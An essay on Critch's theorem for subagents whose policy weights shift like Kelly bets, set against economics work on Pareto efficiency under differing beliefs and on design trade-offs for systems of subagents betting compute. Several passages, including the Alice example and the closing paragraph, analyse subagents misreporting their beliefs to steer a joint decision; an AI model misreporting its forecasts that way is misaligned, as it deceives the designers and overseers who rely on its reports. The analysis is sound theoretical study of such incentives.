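Demski found it odd that subagents following Critch's theorem stake their weight exactly as Kelly bettors stake money. The main reason to bet this way is that one's utility is logarithmic in what one is betting. The forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* criticises other arguments for Kelly betting, including the common one that it suits repeated bets. But a subagent's utility is rarely logarithmic in its weight, because a small change in weight often doesn't affect what the system does, while a slightly larger one can reverse the decision.

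If Alice gave red 55% and Bob gave it 45%, for example, their weights would move to 0.55 and 0.45 after red, and the machine would split the cake as it would have without the bet. A subagent that considered only its own interest would be indifferent to this bet, but would care a great deal about one that could move its weight past 1/3 or 2/3. Critch's rule does not depend on this difference. Demski concluded that the bets make sense for the group as a whole, because exchanging weight this way keeps the joint policy Pareto-optimal even if no single exchange benefits the subagents involved. He did not think it followed that altruists should make Kelly bets with money, arguing that money is something people exchange, whereas weights are more like the prices at which the exchange takes place.

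One reply was that self-interest explains the bets after all. Suppose the value of half a cake varies. Before the colour is known, Alice and Bob each prefer the bet to an equal split as long as half a cake is worth less than 27 to them. After red, with weights of 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, the machine gives Alice the whole cake under the same condition. On this view, the weight Bob keeps after losing records how badly he was willing to let the machine treat him in a situation he thought unlikely, and doesn't benefit him as leftover money would. Bets that don't change any decision do no harm, and the theorem shows only that these weights can describe a Pareto-optimal policy, not that the parties must think in terms of them. Participants in the discussion then accepted that every party would agree, for selfish reasons, to a bet that is an improvement for everyone.

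This reply is right about the policy as a whole, provided that everyone's beliefs are known. If the parties have to report their beliefs, a selfish party may do better by lying. Suppose Alice claims to give red only a 50% chance. After red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she still gets the whole cake. After green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, or about 36% to 64%. Giving Bob everything then scores about 19.3 (64% of 30), less than the 20 from splitting the cake, so the machine splits it. By her real beliefs, Alice expects (0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 20) = 29, more than the 27 she would expect if she were honest. Bob expects 18, less than the 20 he would get if the cake were always split.

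The example shows that a party doesn't always benefit from supplying a model that fits reality, although a third NeurIPS reviewer thought that this incentive removed the problem of cheating. Critch lists honest reporting among the problems still to solve. The rule would reward honesty if each subagent's utility were logarithmic in its weight, since a Kelly bettor does best by spreading its wealth according to its real probabilities. A designer could try to train subagents to value weight this way, but that would replace some of their original aims.

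### When the weights stop moving

Economists had studied similar shifts before Critch. Beker and Espino (2007), in *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, examined economies of Bayesian investors with different priors, in which a Pareto-optimal plan tracks the ratio of the probabilities the investors gave to past events. They showed this ratio settles down if the investors know how the unknown quantity generates the data and none of them has ruled out its true value. Betting then dies away as the investors learn.

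The weights stay changed even after the subagents come to agree. Suppose A and B start with equal weights and watch repeated trials of a method that works 75% of the time. A's prior treats every success rate x as equally likely, while B's has a density of 2x, which favours high rates. At 75%, B's density is 1.5 and A's is 1, so the weights settle at 60% for B and 40% for A. Both then expect the method to work 75% of the time, but B keeps the extra weight because its initial estimate was closer.

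If the subagents are equally wrong and never update their beliefs, their weights never settle. Suppose A is certain that a method works 60% of the time, B is certain that it works 40% of the time, and the true figure is 50%. Each success multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5. Over a long series, A will sometimes have almost all the weight and B will at other times. The system is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as its best member, but keeping the weights equal would have given the correct 50% from the start.

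If subagents have the same prior and the same information, the weights never change, however different the subagents' aims are. Every Kelly bettor gives the event the same probability, the price equals that probability, and nobody bets. In Critch's recursion, P_A(h) and P_B(h) are equal after every history, so they drop out and leave Harsanyi's fixed weights.

Private information needn't change this. Critch assumes that the parties have common knowledge of each other's beliefs before they choose a policy. If they also have a common prior, Aumann's theorem implies that these beliefs are equal, whatever each party saw beforehand. If one party still knows something the other doesn't, Critch suggests that the other might give up some weight in exchange for the information, without either party betting on its own prior.

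Subagents with a common prior can't use bets to find out which of them has the better prior, so the system can learn only through each subagent's own updating.

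## Whether bets on different priors leave the whole system better off

Subagents that agree to a bet each judge their own prospects, not whether the bet helps the system. Suppose A gives a method a 60% chance of working, B gives it 40%, and each stakes 10 units of compute at even odds. Settling the bet uses up 1 more unit from each of them. A expects to gain (0.6 × 9) − (0.4 × 11) = 1 unit, and so does B by its own probabilities, so both agree to the bet. If the system started with 100 units, it ends with 98 whether or not the method works.

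By the usual standard in economics, this bet is a Pareto improvement because A and B each expect, by their own probabilities, to hold 51 units instead of 50. Several economists have argued that this kind of agreement shouldn't count.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagined a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich, fast-modernising neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign products and people to end the old way of life, which they would welcome. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and they think the bridge will leave it intact and add some convenience, because the neighbour's businesses will ignore such a small country. Everyone prefers to build the bridge. Mongin called this spurious unanimity because the parties agree on the option for conflicting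 reasons.

He argued that an observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preference for an option isn't itself a reason. The observer must therefore rely on the people's own reasons. If those conflict, the observer can't adopt them all and has to decide independently who is right. The agreement then counts neither for nor against the bridge. In the compute bet, A's reason is that the method will probably work, and B's is that it will probably fail. If these cancel out, only the loss of 2 units remains, which neither subagent disputes.

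Mongin extended the argument to cases without any uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make people's lives easier. One group wants the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group has the opposite preference. Mongin thought their agreement to build it wouldn't count here either. This extension is much less convincing, because subagents with different aims often compromise by accepting a package for the sake of different parts of it, and a system that ignored such agreements could hardly compromise at all.

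Gilboa and colleagues object only to agreements that depend on incompatible beliefs. In one of their examples, Alice values an apple as much as two bananas and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so they swap. In another, Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each. The trades are mathematically the same if we treat a dollar payable when oil is expensive and a dollar payable when it is cheap as different goods. But Alice and Bob could both gain even if trading used up some of the fruit, whereas if the oil bet costs anything to settle, at least one of Ann and Bill must have an expected loss under any single belief about the oil price.

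Some people would reject this distinction because they see a probability as only part of a mathematical summary of someone's choices, so a difference in probabilities is no more a mistake than a difference in tastes. Gilboa and colleagues accept that this view is coherent, but point out that people criticise each other's probabilities and ask experts for better ones, which they rarely do with tastes. The distinction is harder to defend for parts of one network, where an observer has to infer both beliefs and aims from the same behaviour. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) also notes that it is unclear whether one-off events, such as a hypothetical war in 2060, have a correct probability. Even if both objections hold, the compute bet that loses the system 2 units in every state still leaves it worse off.

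### One belief under which everyone gains

A rule against all trade between parties with different beliefs would also rule out insurance. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of Agnes, whose start-up will either make $10 million or lose the $1 million invested in it. She gives it a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry, who is risk-neutral, gives it only 30%. He invests the $1 million in return for half the profit, and expects to gain (0.3 × 5) − (0.7 × 1) = $0.8 million. The deal doesn't depend on their disagreement, since both would also want it if they shared Agnes's belief.

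The no-betting Pareto condition therefore requires that everyone a trade affects prefer it by their own beliefs, and that there be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The compute bet fails the second requirement. If the method's chance of working is p, A's expected gain, 20p − 11, is positive only if p is above 55%, and B's is positive only if p is below 45%. Even if settlement were free, A would need p above 50% and B would need it below 50%.

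With many states and subagents, the possible beliefs can't be checked one by one. Gilboa and colleagues prove that there is a belief under which every party gains on average exactly when, for every way of weighting the parties, the weighted sum of their utilities rises in at least one state. If everyone gains on average under some belief, any weighted sum also rises on average, so it must rise in some state. The converse uses the minimax theorem for two-player games. A trade can therefore be rejected by finding one weighting under which the weighted sum rises in no state. Equal weights are enough for the compute bet, because the total falls by 2 units in both states.

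Applying the test requires knowing the parties' utilities but not their beliefs, and it identifies trades that would expose them to exploitation. If risk-averse parties make a trade that fails the second part, an outsider who knows only the trade and their utilities can design a further bet that guarantees the outsider a profit. Some of the parties will accept this bet whenever their holdings don't depend on the state.

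But the test has a loophole. Suppose the compute bet also promises each subagent 1,000 units if an event both consider impossible occurs. This doesn't change what either expects, so both still want the bet. The bet now passes, because each would expect to gain about 9 units under a belief that gives that event a 1% chance and splits the rest equally between success and failure. Gilboa and colleagues allow beliefs that nobody holds because parties who disagree may all be wrong, but they acknowledge that the result depends on which states one includes. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, in which everyone must gain under each party's belief. This closes the loophole, and Agnes and Barry's deal still passes.

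Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the condition might also be too narrow for parties that aren't Bayesian, for example when they face ambiguity. Their argument could apply to subagents whose stated probabilities change with the wording of a question.

### Worse by every belief

The compute bet fails the no-betting condition, but that doesn't show that the system would be better off without the bet, because the subagents, by their own beliefs, don't prefer moving back to 50 units each. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) wanted a test that could show this.

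Their example is a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that the filling was natural, and Bob thought there was a 10% chance. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would pay $50 to replace the pillow, which they had to cut open. Each expected to gain (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 100) = $35. A planner who doesn't know the filling can still see that the bet only moves $100 from one person to the other and destroys a pillow.

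In general, the planner judges everyone's prospects using the same belief, and repeats this for every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. An arrangement is belief-neutral inferior to another if it is worse under every one of these beliefs. If the planner gives both subagents' welfare equal weight, the compute bet is inferior to not betting because 98 is less than 100.

Unequal weights could change the answer, since the system would favour the bet if it adopted A's belief and valued A's compute more than three times as highly as B's. A second version of the test needs no weights. Under A's belief, the bet leaves A with 51 units on average and B with 47. If B gave A 2 units instead, A would have 52 and B would have 48, so both would do better. Under any belief between 40% and 60%, some direct transfer leaves both better off than the bet does, because it saves each of them the settlement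 cost.

If settling the bet used no resources and each unit of compute were worth the same in every state, the bet would leave the system no better or worse off, because it would only move compute between subagents. But if the subagents are risk-averse, with logarithmic utility, a bet that takes them from 50 units each to 60 and 40 lowers the sum of their utilities from ln 2,500 to ln 2,400, whichever subagent wins and even if settlement uses no resources.

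The test is sometimes inconclusive. Brunnermeier and colleagues adapt the pillow example so that Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous and that removing it would benefit the public. The bet is then worthwhile overall under Bob's belief but not under Joe's. The same would happen if settling the compute bet required a trial run that produced 4 units of useful work whenever the method worked. The system's expected change would be +0.4 units under A's belief and −0.4 under B's. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend not intervening in such cases.

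The test is paternalistic, since it ignores what the parties prefer by their own beliefs. The justification is that the planner has evidence that some of those beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider people who update badly, for example from overconfidence, and set aside differences in priors. Applying the test to A and B therefore requires an argument that their priors are distorted too. Hanson's reasoning about random seeds supplies one, because a seed unrelated to the method gives no reason to be at 60% or at 40%. The test also misses mistakes that all the parties share, and it doesn't rule out a single subagent wasting its own compute on a long shot.

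### No single probability and utility

If its members differ in both beliefs and aims, a system can still choose like a single Bayesian agent by using their average belief and average aim. Economists found in the 1970s that such an agent would sometimes have to reject what all its members want.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option when every member, judging by their own beliefs, expects another to be better. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result for groups that obey the same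 axioms of rational choice as their members. If the group must follow every unanimous strict preference, one member alone determines its probabilities or its utilities. If it must also follow members who have a preference when the others are indifferent, no rule meets the requirements. Both conclusions hold only if the members' beliefs and values differ enough.

A small case shows why. Let A and B each care only about how many units they hold. On gambles whose probabilities both accept, such as a fair coin flip, Harsanyi's theorem requires the group to value A's units and B's units with fixed weights. Let p be the group's probability that the method works. Now consider a project that affects only A, giving it x units if the method works and y if it fails, where either number can be negative. A wants the project if

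0.6x + 0.4y > 0,

and a group that gives A any weight wants it if

px + (1 − p)y > 0.

These conditions agree for every x and y only if p is 0.6. Projects that affect only B require p to be 0.4 for the same reason. So if both subagents have weight, the group will sometimes oppose a project that one of them wants and the other doesn't mind.

A group with one prior has to refuse some trades that pass the no-betting test, even when both subagents strictly want them. Suppose the group values all units equally and gives a method a 50% chance of working, while A gives it 60%. A project gives A 10 units if the method works and takes 12 from it if the method fails, and gives B 0.1 units either way. A expects to gain 1.2 units and B gains 0.1, but the group expects a total loss of 0.9. It refuses because it thinks A is overconfident, which seems reasonable. The project still passes the no-betting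 test, since both subagents would expect to gain at 60%.

The conflict disappears if the subagents share either beliefs or aims. If both give the method the same probability, the group can use that probability. If they disagree about the method but both want to maximise the total, they both want a project only when it is worthwhile at both 40% and 60%. It is then worthwhile at every probability in between, so the group can use any probability in that range.

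Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, avoided the impossibility by requiring the group to follow its members' shared preferences in fewer cases. They describe two gentlemen who both prefer a duel to no duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning, and argue that the men's agreement doesn't oblige society to approve. Under their condition, the group must be indifferent between two options if every member is, but only when all members accept the same probabilities for the options' outcomes. They prove that this holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted combination of the members' probabilities and its utility is a weighted combination of their utilities. With equal weights, A and B's group would give the method a 50% chance, value all units equally and refuse the costly bet.

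Averaging can also go wrong when people have different information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball, with replacement, from an urn with few white balls, and each sees only their own. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and both people draw white. Each then gives a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, so their average is also 10%. But someone who heard both estimates and knew the set-up would realise that both had drawn white, so the number is certainly even. The group should pool its information instead of averaging its estimates, and the same applies to subagents trained on different data.

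Averaging the members' probabilities before updating can also give a different result from averaging them afterwards, even if the members see the same evidence, such as the earlier positive test that multiplied both subagents' odds by four.

| Belief that the method works | Before the test | After a positive test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85.7% |
| B | 40% | 72.7% |
| Equal average of A and B | 50% | 79.2% |
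| A group that starts at the average and updates by Bayes' rule | 50% | 80% |

A group that always takes the equal average is therefore not Bayesian. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that, under mild conditions, a group stays rational as evidence arrives only if it combines beliefs geometrically, which here means averaging the logarithms of the odds. After the test, A's odds are 6 to 1 and B's are 8 to 3, so their geometric mean is 4 to 1, or 80%. Ordinary averaging also gives 80% if the weights on the forecasts shift to 56% for A and 44% for B, in proportion to the probability each gave to a positive test.

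Critch's rule resolves the impossibility differently. It satisfies every unanimous preference, but only because the weights on the subagents' aims change as well. The resulting policy can fail both tests for bets. In his cake example, no single probability that the cake looks red would let Alice and Bob both expect more than the 20 each would get by always splitting it. Under the policy, their utilities total 30 whichever colour the cake is, compared with 40 if they split it.

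Given these results, an observer who sees a system of subagents consistently act as one expected-utility maximiser, with a single prior and fixed aims, can conclude only that the subagents share a prior, that they share their aims, that one of them is in control, or that the system sometimes refuses what all of them want. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a committee whose members disagree could still become a single utility maximiser by betting. This may fail, because after such bets the committee's aims depend on who predicted well.

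### What a designer gives up

If subagents can bet freely, the system loses the compute used to settle their bets. The bets will also leave compute in the wrong place if subagents need a minimum amount to run their jobs. In the example where settlement uses compute, the losing subagent has 39 units left, so it can't run a job that needs 45, and the winner may have no use for its extra 9. But betting shows which subagents predict well and gives them a reason to look for evidence. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that traders who share a prior collect too little information, because others can learn some of it from their trades without collecting it themselves. Disagreement can make up for this by letting each trader expect a profit.

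Forbidding bets avoids those harms but gives up these benefits. It also requires a way to tell bets from insurance. The no-betting condition can do this if the designer knows each subagent's utility and closes the loophole for events that nobody believes in. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for such restrictions strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as pension funds. Subagents are in a similar position if the compute belongs to the system and they hold it only to do their work. People might claim a right to bet their own money on a mistaken belief, but a subagent would have a weaker claim to bet the system's compute.

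A fee may be simpler than a ban. By Hellman's bound, a fee of a fifth of the stake, together with any settlement cost, would stop A and B's bets of any size. The system should put the fee in a common pool, so that it loses nothing if a subagent pays the fee anyway. Small settlement costs are the worst case, because they waste compute without discouraging the bet.

Imposing one prior removes the reason to bet. If both subagents adopt 50%, they keep their 100 units. But the system can no longer find out whether one of the original priors was better, and if the new prior is wrong, every subagent will make the same mistake. The system will also refuse projects like the one that A and B both wanted, although that may be no loss if A was overconfident.

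A designer could instead let the subagents keep their own priors and use their forecasts only to set the system's probability. The system would start with equal weights on the forecasts and adjust them by Bayes' rule as outcomes came in, while each subagent's share of the compute stayed fixed. This would keep most of the learning that bets provide, with no bets to settle and no subagent losing the compute it needs. But a subagent whose aims differ from the others' could misreport its forecast to steer the joint decision, so the designer would have to make the reward for accuracy larger than anything such a subagent could gain from lying.
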